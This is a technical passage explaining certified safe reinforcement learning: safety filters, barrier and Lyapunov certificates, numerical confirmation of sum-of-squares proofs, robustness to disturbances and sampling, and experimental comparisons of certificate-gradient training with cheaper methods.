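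A common remedy is to add a penalty c‖u − v‖² to the training loss, as *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) does. The penalty's gradient with respect to v is 2c(v − u), so gradient descent moves the proposal towards the boundary. Like the gradient of the squared slack penalty, it shrinks near the boundary, so with small steps the proposal in the example approaches (0.5, 0.5) but never enters the region where the reward gradient could move it to (0, 0). Markgraf and colleagues illustrate a policy that stops on the boundary in this way. Measuring the distance to a slightly smaller set, such as u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.9, would move the proposal across the boundary.

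Walter and colleagues also test another correction, the ray mask, which shrinks every action towards the centre of the safe set. Different proposed actions therefore remain different after the correction, so no direction of the gradient vanishes. If the sets of permitted and safe actions are balls with the same centre, the mask multiplies the gradient along the ray by the ratio of their radii. However, the mask also alters actions that were already safe.

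The engineer can also leave the filter out of the gradient and treat it as part of the environment. The learner then relies on a critic, a network that predicts the return from a state and an action. A perfect critic would be flat along the normal, so the same information would be missing, but an imperfect one may smooth over the flat region. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when training differentiated through the filter, but with suitable penalties this approach matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

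### The barrier has to be valid

The projection handles one state at a time, so solving it does not show that B is a valid barrier function. The guarantee requires B to be a control barrier function, which means that every state in the safe region has some permitted input that satisfies the inequality.

A safety filter can fail if its certificate B doesn't account for limits on the input. Let dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. From any x above 1, the state grows even with u = −1, so only states with |x| ≤ 1 can be kept safe. Suppose the filter uses B = x² − 3 with λ = −1. At x = 1.2 it requires only u ≤ −0.55, which is within the input limit, although no sequence of permitted inputs can now keep the system safe. The projection first becomes infeasible at about x = 1.39. With B = x² − 1, a permitted action exists at every state with |x| ≤ 1, and the filter keeps the system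 in that region.

A differentiable layer can help tune the constraint. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts barrier inequalities in such a layer and trains the policy together with the function that replaces λ. It puts Lyapunov conditions for stability in the loss instead, which encourages those conditions without enforcing them. The proof that the barrier is valid still has to come from elsewhere, for example from an SOS program or a control-invariant set, which is a set of states that some permitted policy never leaves.

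### PS2-RL

Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, avoids computing this set explicitly. It starts from a small base set around an equilibrium, with a linear controller that provably keeps the system inside it. Outside the base set, a backup policy is trained to steer the system there without entering an unsafe state. The safe set consists of every state from which the backup policy safely reaches the base set within a fixed time T. The safe set is control-invariant because the backup policy can always bring the system into the base set, where the linear controller keeps it.

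In the scalar system with |u| ≤ 1, the size of the safe set depends strongly on the backup policy. Let the base set be |x| ≤ 0.1, with controller u = −1.5x. If the backup also uses u = −1.5x, it reaches the base set within one time unit only from |x| ≤ 0.16. Full braking reaches it in that time from |x| ≤ 0.67, and from |x| ≤ 0.88 if T is two time units. A poor backup policy shrinks the safe set but does not invalidate it, because the software simulates the backup from each state it visits, so the learned backup needs no certificate of its own.

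Training has two phases:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the backup policy. A run that safely reaches the base set after N steps earns βᴺ, with β below 1, and any other run earns nothing, so the policy learns to arrive safely and quickly.
2. The backup is frozen, and a second network learns the task through a projection layer. At each state, the layer simulates the backup and calculates how the current input would shift each point of that trajectory. Every point gives a linear inequality in u, and a final inequality keeps the end of the trajectory in the base set.

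Inside the safe set, the backup's own action always satisfies these inequalities, so the projection has a solution. The guarantee holds for any weights of the second network, including untrained ones. It assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, that the base set is certified, and that the dynamics are deterministic and exactly known, with the input entering linearly. It also assumes that the constraints are enforced exactly at all times, whereas the software enforces them at a finite list of times and to a solver tolerance.

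Yun and colleagues tested two tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe region. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables tries to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, in a lane that allows only 1.8. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables tries to follow a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, under a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method from ten random seeds and ran 1,000 episodes per seed. The errors below are typical distances from the reference, measured sideways for the vehicle and in position for the quadrotor.

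| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with explicit barrier (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Switch to recovery policy (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
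| Small penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Expected-cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Expected-cost limit (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The comparison with the hand-designed backup is the most informative, because only the backup differs. On the quadrotor, the learned backup recovered from 84 per cent of test states, against 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. The explicit-barrier result for the quadrotor is weaker evidence about barriers in general, because Yun and colleagues considered SOS synthesis impractical at ten dimensions and used a construction that could correct only the thrust, not the rotation. None of the baselines trains a policy through a whole-policy certificate.

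Yun and colleagues tested the projection layer in an ablation on the quadrotor. When they removed the layer from a policy trained with it, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in every episode, so the network had not learned to be safe on its own. When they added the layer to an ordinary tracking policy after training, every episode was safe, but training through the layer gave errors 41 to 45 per cent lower. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the better policy had also trained for longer and with the layer active. A fairer test would train a third policy for the same time with the layer in the environment and no gradient through it.

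On one GPU, the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes to train and the task policy 12.75 hours. Each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but lengthened the second phase by only 13 per cent.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

A disturbance can push the state outside the safe set, and an invalid barrier can require control inputs beyond the actuators' limits. The projection is then infeasible and its optimality conditions have no solution, so a standard differentiable layer cannot compute a gradient.

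An elastic formulation lets the constraint give way at a price. For one inequality, it minimises

½‖u − v‖² + s²/(2γ), subject to aᵀu − b ≤ s and s ≥ 0,

where s is the violation and a small γ makes violations expensive. If v breaks the constraint, the solution and its derivative are

u = v − a(aᵀv − b)/(‖a‖² + γ) and du/dv = I − aaᵀ/(‖a‖² + γ).

These are the earlier formulas with γ added to the denominator. A fraction γ/(‖a‖² + γ) of both the original violation and the gradient along the normal remains. For the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 with γ = 0.02, this fraction is about 1 per cent. Elasticity therefore restores little of the missing gradient unless the engineer accepts a large violation.

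It is mainly useful when constraints conflict. In the scalar system with the invalid barrier x² − 3, the filter at x = 1.5 requires u ≤ −1.25, but the actuator allows only u ≥ −1. Relaxing both constraints equally gives an input close to −1.125, which the actuator cannot produce. Relaxing only the barrier gives u = −1 and a violation of 0.25. This is the best available action, but the state still reaches the unsafe set after about 0.7 time units.

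At x = 1.5, the actuator limit fixes the executed action at −1, so the derivative of that action with respect to the proposal is zero. A loss that includes the violation can still be used to train the earlier actions that led there, because the violation grows at a rate of about 2.2 per unit of x.

Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *ELASTIC ODYN*, built a solver and a differentiable layer on this principle. The engineer chooses which constraints may be violated, and the layer differentiates the optimality conditions of the relaxed problem. In about 800 comparisons with finite differences, on feasible and infeasible problems, the mean relative error of the layer's derivatives stayed below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in every category. The solver also solved all five deliberately infeasible test problems at high accuracy, while Gurobi solved two and ProxQP none. On a standard benchmark of difficult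 quadratic programs, it failed least often at medium accuracy (3.9 per cent), but at high accuracy it failed more often than either competitor (15.5 per cent).

In a learning test, the layer estimated a four-legged robot's mass, centre of mass, friction and force limit from 36 force observations. The initial guesses made exact force balance impossible in every pose, so Papatheodorou and colleagues relaxed the balance equations and kept the contact limits as hard constraints. Training converged about as well as with QPLayer, an earlier layer that also accepts infeasible problems, and the gradients were more accurate. In a walking task, the relaxation left small violations, such as feet that sank slightly into the ground. All the tests were simulations, and none trained a safety filter. In a safety filter, a positive s means the guarantee no longer applies, so the controller should raise an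 alarm or hand over to an emergency procedure.

*FAITH* (2026) trains a second network to correct the actions instead of solving a projection at run time. According to the paper, this filter suits high-dimensional action spaces and still gives an output when no acceptable action exists. However, both the constraint and the correction are learned, so errors in either can let unsafe actions through.

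### Choosing between a filter and a whole-policy certificate

A filter is the better choice when the engineer has a valid barrier function or a certified base set, an accurate model, and enough computing power to solve a quadratic program at every step. It suits large networks because the program's size does not depend on the number of weights. The quadrotor's projection has four unknowns, one per input, whereas a Gram matrix for a degree-6 polynomial in the quadrotor's ten state variables would have 286 rows, even without encoding the network.

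A whole-policy certificate suits small systems with simple policies, particularly when the controller's hardware cannot solve an optimisation problem every few milliseconds. Its proof covers the policy itself, so safety does not depend on a solver continuing to work after deployment. The certificate is also more direct when the system must converge to a target, because a barrier filter does not ensure convergence.

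An engineer can also combine certificate training with a safety filter by training a small polynomial policy through its certificate, keeping the barrier function B, and using B to filter a much larger network. At every state the certificate covers, the small policy's action satisfies the barrier inequality. If that action also respects the input limits, B is a valid control barrier function at those states, and the filter always has a feasible action.

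## Confirming the certificate after training

At the end of training, the engineer has policy parameters θ, a polynomial B and several Gram matrices, all stored as floating-point numbers. The reported slack is something like 10⁻⁶ instead of zero, and the coefficient equations hold only approximately. Wang and colleagues derive the soundness of their method from c* = 0 and describe no check for solver error. Such output suggests that a valid proof exists with values close to these, but the engineer still has to construct it and then check whether the model it uses matches the real machine.

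Some published certificates are wrong. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) examines a degree-6 polynomial that was supposed to enclose every state a small two-variable program could reach, and shows that it does not. *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) traces unreliable results to causes such as rounding errors, ill-conditioned problems and problems with no strictly feasible solution.

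### From an approximate solution to a proof

In the scalar system with B = x² − 2 and λ = −1, the policy θ = 1.55 has the rate-of-change expression 0.1x² + 2. With w = (1, x), its Gram matrix is Q = diag(2, 0.1). Suppose the solver returns this Q, but the coefficients of its B contain small errors, so that the expression recomputed from them is

p(x) = 2.000001 + 0.000001x + 0.099999x².

The largest difference between a coefficient of p and the matching coefficient of wᵀQw is the residual, here δ = 10⁻⁶. The whole difference equals wᵀEw for some symmetric matrix E with no entry larger than δ in size. If Q and E have s rows, the eigenvalues of E lie between −sδ and sδ. Therefore Q + E has no negative eigenvalue, and p is a sum of squares, whenever

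smallest eigenvalue of Q ≥ sδ.

In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1 and sδ is 0.000002, so the certificate is confirmed. A residual as large as 0.05 would have been acceptable. For the policy θ = 1.5000001, the Gram matrix is diag(2, 2 × 10⁻⁷), and the residual of 10⁻⁶ is ten times too large. This policy is also safe, but the solver's output does not prove it.

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, turn this into a procedure:

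1. Confirm that every monomial of p is a product of two entries of w.
2. Recompute δ with rigorous bounds on the rounding errors, ignoring the value that the solver reports.
3. Attempt a Cholesky decomposition of Q − sδI, which in exact arithmetic fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. First subtract a little more from the diagonal to cover rounding errors in the decomposition itself.

For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries of ordinary size, the extra amount in step 3 is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The term sδ is much larger, reaching 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 rows and a typical residual of 10⁻⁸. The procedure takes much less time than solving the SDP. Martin-Dorel and Roux built it into ValidSDP, a library for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), which also checks the mathematical argument behind the procedure. In a demonstration by Roux, ValidSDP proved in 0.46 seconds that a three-variable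 polynomial with about 80 terms is never negative.

To certify a barrier function, the engineer treats the computed coefficients of B and of the multipliers as exact and applies the test to each of the three barrier expressions. The multipliers need only the eigenvalue check, because their Gram matrices define them, which leaves no residual. Any B that passes is a certificate, even if it differs slightly from the one the solver was meant to compute.

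### Getting a usable margin

The test fails when Q has an eigenvalue too close to zero, which is common after optimisation. *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, a guide for the MATLAB modelling toolbox YALMIP, explains that the optimal solution from an SDP solver is very often slightly infeasible. The remedy is to solve again without an objective, adding a constraint that keeps the former objective's value just short of its optimum. Solvers tend to return a point near the centre of the feasible region for such a problem, so the Gram matrices usually have positive eigenvalues.

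After training, the engineer can fix θ, remove the slack and search for any B that satisfies the conditions. Roux recommends padding the SDP by replacing the constraint Q ⪰ 0 with Q − sδI ⪰ 0, where δ comes from the solver's stopping tolerance. A solution that meets the tolerance should then pass the test.

Some zero eigenvalues come from the problem itself. With λ = 0, the scalar expression is 2(θ − 1)x² and its Gram matrix is diag(0, 2(θ − 1)), so no policy has a positive margin. Removing the monomial 1 from w leaves the single entry 2(θ − 1), which is positive for θ > 1. The removal is valid for B = β₂x² + β₀ because dB/dt has no constant or linear term, whatever the rounding errors in β₂ and β₀. Lyapunov conditions need the same treatment at the target.

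Removing unnecessary monomials also makes the solution more accurate. In a four-variable example from YALMIP's *Pre- and post-processing sum-of-squares programs*, the toolbox first cut the list from 365 monomials to 137. A second pass, based on the numerical solution, removed another 31 and reduced the residual by several orders of magnitude.

### Exact arithmetic

The engineer can also obtain a proof by replacing the floating-point numbers with fractions and satisfying the equations exactly. In the example, the engineer divides each coefficient error equally among the Gram entries that contribute to it, so the identity p = wᵀQw now holds exactly. The corrected matrix has diagonal entries 2.000001 and 0.099999 and off-diagonal entries 0.0000005. Its first entry and determinant are both positive, so it has no negative eigenvalue.

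*Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) uses this kind of rational recovery for safety conditions much like the ones here. The main drawbacks are that the fractions can grow very long and that, according to *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014), rounding and projection may fail if the problem has no strictly feasible solution. If they fail, one can keep the solver's squares, compute the exact error polynomial that remains, and bound it over the state space. If every variable lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the example that sum is 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a condition with a reserve of 10⁻⁵ on that interval would still hold.

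*Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) gives a more general repair that does not need a strictly positive definite numerical Gram matrix. The repair adds a constant to each condition, large enough to turn the rounded expression into an exact sum-of-squares certificate, and then adjusts the unknown polynomial to offset these constants. For a barrier program, the adjustment must be a polynomial that satisfies all three conditions with slack, so the policy still needs a margin. The repair also depends on how the state space is described. It has no valid starting point for a box described by linear inequalities such as 3 − x ≥ 0 and 3 + x ≥ 0, but it has one if the description includes 9 − x² ≥ 0.

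LP certificates are easier to confirm. The simplex method ends at a corner of the feasible region, so the engineer can re-solve that corner's active equations using exact fractions and check the signs of the weights. An interior-point method returns only an approximate solution for an LP, as it does for an SDP.

### Training against the verifier

Numerical error matters more when the verifier has guided the training. In the earlier example with B = x² − 2 and λ = 0, the slack is c* = 2(1 − θ) for θ < 1. Suppose the return is −θ. If the software accepts any slack up to 10⁻⁶, it accepts every θ from 0.9999995 upwards. An engineer who chose θ at random between 0 and 2 and verified it once would have about a one in four million chance of a false pass. A learner that maximises return among the accepted policies always chooses θ = 0.9999995, which is unsafe. From x = 1, the state reaches the unsafe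 set after 1.4 million time units, or 16 days if the unit is a second.

That failure is slow because the example is well scaled. In a badly scaled system, the same coefficient error can hide a much larger violation. The solver's error may also vary with θ, and the learner can then drift towards policies where that error hides a violation.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. Optimised solutions tend to end up slightly infeasible, and an unsquared slack penalty drives the policy to the boundary by design. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (Lasserre and Magron, 2018) explains some known wrong results by showing that an inaccurate solver in effect solves a problem with slightly perturbed data. A learner coupled to such a solver would optimise against the perturbed conditions. None of this measures how often certified training produces a false certificate.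 A direct experiment would train policies with and without the verifier's gradient, collect those that the training solver accepts, and compare how many in each group fail a rigorous check.

Setting the target margin well above the solver's error removes most of the risk and lowers the return only slightly. In the example, requiring 2(θ − 1) ≥ 0.001 gives θ = 1.0005 and lowers the return by 0.0005.

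### A second, independent check

Solving the certificate program again with a different solver can quickly expose errors specific to the first. But Henrion and colleagues point out that solver tolerances alone guarantee nothing. A second solver also won't reveal a wrong sign in the program, because both are solving the same program.

Testing B directly with a symbolic tool gives stronger protection. The three barrier conditions are ordinary polynomial inequalities, so the tool can check them without the Gram matrices or multipliers. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) rounds its numerical results to fractions and verifies them in Mathematica. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists Redlog and Z3 as alternatives. Symbolic methods become very slow as the number of variables grows. For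 larger systems, the engineer may have to rely on the residual test, using separate code to rebuild the polynomials from the original equations of motion.

The check should use the parameter values that the device will use. If the controller stores θ in single precision, rounding can change each parameter by about six parts in a hundred million, which is enough to affect whether a policy on the boundary passes.

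An engineer can safely repeat a rigorous check until some policy passes, because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. This isn't true of sampled tests, because an engineer who keeps retraining until 10,000 simulations show no violation is selecting for policies whose failures the simulations miss.

### Estimated parameters and disturbances

Even an exact proof holds only for the equations used in it, including any estimated parameters α. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their estimate converges to the true values. They suggest treating a known estimation error as a bounded disturbance but do not derive a bound on it.

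The robust version of the condition requires dB/dt ≤ λB for every α in an interval, with the same B throughout. For dx/dt = αx + u with α between 0.9 and 1.1, the policy u = −θx needs θ ≥ 1.1 instead of θ ≥ 1. If α enters the dynamics linearly, the engineer has to check only the 2ᵏ corners of the parameter region, where k is the number of parameters. Treating α as extra variables in the polynomials also works but usually takes more computation. For the attitude-control task, with six state variables and two unknown parameters, the corner method needs four copies of the rate-of-change condition, each with a 28-row Gram matrix, while the extra-variable method needs one matrix with up to 165 rows.

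The interval also has to be narrow enough. In that task, α₁ multiplies the control torque on the first angular velocity, and its initial interval runs from −1 to 2. This includes 0, where the torque has no effect on that velocity, so no policy can bring the system to rest for every value in the interval. The engineer first has to narrow the interval with data and justify its endpoints.

A disturbance d with |d| ≤ D changes the scalar system to dx/dt = x + u + d. The worst disturbance pushes the state outward, so the robust condition for B = x² − b is

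2(1 − θ)x² + 2D|x| ≤ λ(x² − b).

With λ = 0, the check accepted every safe policy when there was no disturbance, but now it accepts none, because the left side is positive near x = 0. The best choice is λ = 1 − θ, and the check then passes when θ ≥ 1 + D/√b. For D = 0.2, this means θ ≥ 1.14 with b = 2 and θ ≥ 1.101 with b = 3.9. Safety requires θ ≥ 1.1, so with a well-chosen B, nearly all of the increase in the required θ is needed for safety.

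### Sampled control

The continuous-time proof assumes that the input changes at every instant, but a digital controller holds each input for a period h. In the scalar system without disturbance, each period multiplies the state by

1 − (θ − 1)(eʰ − 1).

With h = 0.1, this factor is below −1 when θ is above about 20. The policy θ = 25 passes the continuous check with λ = 0, but when a sampled controller runs it, the state goes from 1 to −1.52 and then to 2.32, which is inside the unsafe set.

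One remedy is to certify the sampled system directly by bounding B at the next sample and between samples, but this raises the degree of the polynomials. If B has degree 4 and a cubic map gives the next state, B at the next state has degree 12, whereas B's rate of change under cubic dynamics has degree 6.

The other remedy keeps the continuous condition and adds an allowance for the outdated input. In the region where B = x² − 2 is at most zero, the state moves at a speed of at most (1 + θ)√2, so the measurement is wrong by at most h times that speed. At the edge of the region, dB/dt is still negative if

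h < (θ − 1)/(θ(θ + 1)).

For θ = 2, this permits sampling periods up to 0.17, although the true limit is about 1.1. The allowance is simple to compute but may call for a much faster controller than necessary. Stronger feedback soon stops helping, because the bound is at most 0.172 for any θ.

### Leaving the modelled region

The rate-of-change condition holds only on the state space X. In the lane-keeping task of Wang and colleagues, X is a ball of radius 3, and the unsafe set is a ball of radius 1 centred on the edge of X. More than half of the unsafe set is therefore outside X. A trajectory that left X could enter the unsafe set without violating anything in the proof. Their definitions assume that trajectories stay in X.

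Detailleur and colleagues give an example in which an unstable system passes a local SDP check of Lyapunov conditions. The system doubles its state at every step. On the region |x| ≤ 1/2, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is nonnegative and decreases at every step from any nonzero state, so it passes the check. V decreases because it has a peak at the target, x = 0, and the state moves away from the target until it leaves the region.

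To repair this for a barrier function, the engineer must require B > 0 on the whole edge of X as well as on the unsafe states. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 then cannot reach the edge. This requirement rejects policies that would leave X briefly and return without harm, and it may require a B of higher degree. For a Lyapunov function, the engineer must find a level r for which the set V ≤ r lies inside X and contains the initial states, and V must be positive away from the target.

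### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can put these questions to the developers of a certified policy, whether it appears in a paper or a product:

1. Can an outsider obtain the exact policy, certificate and equations of motion, with the same numerical precision as the deployed controller?
2. Do the conditions exclude trivial certificates such as B = 0 and V = 0?
3. How large is the margin, and does it exceed a residual that the developers recomputed without relying on the solver's report?
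4. Which method, other than the solver used in training, confirmed the final certificate?
5. Does the proof cover a single estimated model or a range of parameters, and what data justify that range?
6. How large a disturbance and how large a measurement error does the proof allow?
7. Does it account for the sampling period, computation delays and actuator limits?
8. What proves that trajectories stay inside the modelled region?
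9. Did simulations of the original equations, including starts near the edge of the certified region, produce any violation?
10. What does the controller do if the real system leaves the conditions that the proof assumes?

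## Does training through the certificate work better than cheaper methods?

A rigorous final check proves the same thing about a policy whichever method trained it. Differentiating the certificate search is therefore worth the extra computation only if more policies pass the check as a result, or if they pass with a larger margin or a higher return. Training that ignores the certificate conditions is a weak baseline for this comparison, and a stronger one includes the conditions in the loss using less computation, for example by evaluating them at sampled states.

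### The original comparison

Wang and colleagues compared their joint method with stochastic value gradients (SVG), which also differentiates the return through a model of the system. The SVG baseline penalised safety violations in simulation, and for stability, its reward decreased with distance from the target. They searched for a certificate after every SVG update but did not use the result in training.

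| System | State variables | Certificate | Joint method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | Barrier | Degree 2 | None (policy unsafe) |
| Pendulum | 2 | Lyapunov | Degree 2 | None |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Lyapunov | Degree 2 | Degree 2 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Barrier | Degree 4 | None |
| Attitude control | 6 | Lyapunov | Degree 2 | None |

The joint method did better on all four systems. If each method were equally likely to win on any one system, this would happen one time in 16. The paper reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

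An earlier version of the paper used a three-state system instead of attitude control. On that system the baseline did find a Lyapunov function, of degree 4, and the joint method found a quadratic one. Unlike the final version, the earlier one also included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no model of the system. It compared PPO only on learning speed and final performance, because certificates are hard to generate for a policy learned without a model.

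The baseline ran the certificate search but discarded the result, so the comparison is evidence that feeding the result back helps. It doesn't show that the feedback has to be the derivative of an LP or SDP. Wang and colleagues set aside methods that train on sampled certificate conditions, arguing that these need a known model. But their verifier uses the current estimate of the physical parameters, and a loss on sampled states could use the same estimate.

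The pendulum result is also weaker than it looks. With mass and length equal to 1, the printed equation is

dω/dt = −g sin φ − 0.1ω + u,

where φ is the angle and ω = dφ/dt. The paper calls this pendulum inverted, but at φ = 0 the equation describes one that hangs straight down. Without any control, its mechanical energy is

V = ½ω² + g(1 − cos φ), with dV/dt = −0.1ω² ≤ 0.

In the variables s = sin φ and c = cos φ, V is the quadratic sum of squares ½ω² + (g/2)(s² + (1 − c)²), so the SDP can certify u = 0, the joint method's starting policy. If the experiments used the printed equation, the joint method didn't need to learn anything to get its certificate. The baseline's failure would then mean that reward training produced policies the verifier could not certify. One possible cause is the policy's cosine term. Unless another term cancels it, it applies a torque even at the target, so the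 pendulum cannot rest there and no proper Lyapunov function exists for that point.

### Certificate gradients and sampled states

The pendulum experiments in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* are a better test because they include a sampled baseline. One group of controllers was trained on the gradient of the certified margin, another on a loss evaluated at a grid of states, and a third without certificate information. The table gives the average margin and the share of runs that passed. The results come from five runs for one and two pendulums and a single run for three.

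| Pendulums | Certificate gradient | Sampled loss | No certificate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0274 (100%) | 0.0234 (100%) | −0.80 (20%) |
| 2 | 0.0036 (100%) | 0.0024 (100%) | 0.0019 (100%) |
| 3 | 0.0021 (100%) | 0.0014 (100%) | 0.0014 (100%) |

The certificate gradient did not certify any system that the sampled loss failed on, but it gave margins that were 17 per cent larger for one pendulum and 50 per cent larger for two and three. The difference is about twice its standard error for one pendulum and about four times for two. When Gursoy and Mansard repeated the one-pendulum test with ten random seeds, both methods again passed every time, and the gap was 0.004 to 0.005.

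The extra margin has some practical value because dV/dt ≤ 0 still holds under any modelling error that raises dV/dt by no more than the margin. If V has the same scale in both cases, a two-pendulum controller trained on the certificate gradient tolerates a 50% larger error.

Training without a certificate may be better than its 20 per cent pass rate suggests. The average margin of −0.80 has a standard error of 0.75, which would fit four runs near −0.05 and one near −3.8, so most of the failures may have been narrow. An engineer could also retry until a run passes. This would take five attempts on average, or 57 seconds at 11.4 seconds each, which is about as long as one run with the certificate gradient. This estimate is rough because the pass rate comes from one success in five runs. The sampled loss is a better choice than either, because it passed every time and took 28 seconds per run.

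Blocking the gradient had a much larger effect than replacing it with samples. For one pendulum, the controller had a margin of −0.323 when training solved the certificate program but discarded the derivative, compared with 0.028 when training used the derivative. For two pendulums, discarding the derivative gave the same margin as training without a certificate. This confirms that solving the program doesn't help without the derivative, but a blocked gradient is a weak baseline because it gives the controller no information about the certificate conditions.

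Gursoy and Mansard also tested the single-pendulum controllers under changed conditions. The certificate-trained controller's advantage over the sampled one was 0.002 to 0.003 with stronger gravity or weaker damping, and 0.008 on a larger region. Under the hardest combination of changes, the advantage was only 0.0005, and the certificate-trained controller passed 95.7 per cent of the time.

### A stronger check instead of a better gradient

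Another set of tests on coupled systems varied the certificate as well as the training signal. The order of a certificate sets the degree of the polynomials in its proof. DSOS is a cheaper relative of SOS that requires each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative, and a linear program can express it. The margins were:

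| Certificate | Order | Certificate gradient | Sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSOS | 2 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| DSOS | 3 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Sparse SOS | 2 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| Sparse SOS | 3 | 0.135 | 0.104 |

Raising the order of the SOS check helped more than changing the training signal. A controller trained on samples and checked at order 3 had twice the margin of one trained on the gradient of an order-2 check. The SOS solves took at most 0.007 seconds at either order, so the stronger check adds almost no computing time in systems this small.

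The certificate gradient made the largest relative difference with the weakest certificate, order-2 DSOS, where it tripled the margin. This is probably because the gradient steers the controller towards policies that are easy to certify with this particular verifier. That helps when a stronger verifier is impractical. Otherwise, switching to a stronger one gives much of the same benefit. With the sampled loss, moving from DSOS to SOS at order 2 raised the margin from 0.014 to 0.047.

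Using DSOS did not reduce training time either, although it is designed to need less computation than SOS. On two pendulums, training through DSOS took 97 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for sparse SOS, and ended with a smaller margin.

These margins do not appear to be artefacts of the solver. In the control experiments, a separate program rebuilt the polynomial inequalities from saved certificates. It accepted all 18 feasible test cases and wrongly certified none of the 36 infeasible or near-boundary ones.

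### A design task with a certified requirement

The strongest result for the certificate gradient comes from the design task mentioned earlier, which is not a control problem. Each design's certified lower bound must beat a reference value by at least 0.005. The networks trained on problems of size 24 and 48. The results below are for size 160, the largest unseen size, and cover six designs from each of five training runs.

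| Training signal | Designs that failed | Runs with failures | Worst margin | Training solves per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate gradient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 | 0.0056 | 480 |
| Finite differences | 6 of 30 | 1 of 5 | −0.0146 | 3,360 |
| Sampled loss | 12 of 30 | 2 of 5 | −0.0062 | 0 |
| Gradient blocked | 30 of 30 | 5 of 5 | −0.0082 | 480 |

The six designs from each run share a network, and at this size they either all failed or all succeeded, so each method has only five independent outcomes. The certificate gradient succeeded in all five runs and the sampled loss in three. If the two methods were equally reliable, the two failures would both fall on the sampled loss 22 per cent of the time. The gap between the certificate gradient and the blocked gradient is far less likely to be due to chance (one in 252), but the blocked gradient's failure is unsurprising because blocking removes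 the only signal about the requirement.

Finite differences estimate the same derivative as the certificate gradient but need seven times as many solves. A different kind of information therefore can't explain why one finite-difference run failed at size 160. Either errors in the estimate changed the course of training, or the outcome is sensitive to any small change. In the second case, the certificate gradient's perfect record would be weaker evidence of its reliability than it appears.

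The sampled loss had the highest average margin, 0.0205, compared with 0.0114 for the certificate gradient, but its results varied much more between runs. An engineer can use this variation by training several networks and keeping one that passes. If each sampled run succeeds with probability 0.6, at least one of three succeeds with probability 0.94. Checking the results takes only a few solves.

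### Different ways to differentiate the same program

The choice of method for computing the certificate gradient made no visible difference to the outcome in Yang and colleagues' vehicle-platoon benchmark. The task was to learn two matrices from recorded motion, one for when the vehicles communicate normally and one for when communication is lost. The training loss was the prediction error minus a multiple of the stability margin t*. A positive margin proves that the platoon is stable however it switches between the two modes.

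With three, five and ten vehicles, the final margins were about 0.0084, 0.0063 and 0.0034. At each size, the four ways of differentiating the program gave margins within 0.0002 of one another. The program fixes the trace of P at 1, so t* cannot exceed 1/d for a system with d state variables. As a share of that limit, the margins rise slightly with size, from about 8 to 10 per cent, so their absolute decline does not mean that longer platoons are less stable.

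Small errors in the gradient did little harm in this task, but the methods differed in speed. With ten vehicles, training took 129 seconds with dOPT and 3.6 hours with CVXPYLayers. The benchmark did not include a run without the margin term, so it does not show that the certificate was needed. If the true dynamics were already stable under switching, fitting the recorded motion alone might have produced a positive margin.

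### Counterexample-guided training

Fixed samples can miss the states where a policy fails. Counterexample-guided training looks for those states and adds them to the training data. The method of Hu and colleagues trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the Lyapunov function V. At each training state z, the loss penalises the amounts by which V(z) falls below ε‖z‖² and dV/dt rises above −ε‖z‖², where ε is a small margin. Training first fits V to a simple quadratic, then repeats the following steps:

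1. Hold both networks fixed and search for states that violate the conditions. The search can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the state, train a network to generate bad states, or use a swarm of candidate states that needs no gradients.
2. Add the violating states to the data and train both networks on the enlarged set.
3. When the search finds no more violations, run a verifier that divides the state space into boxes and tries to prove the conditions on each one with interval arithmetic.
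4. If the proof fails on a box, add violating states from around it and return to step 1.

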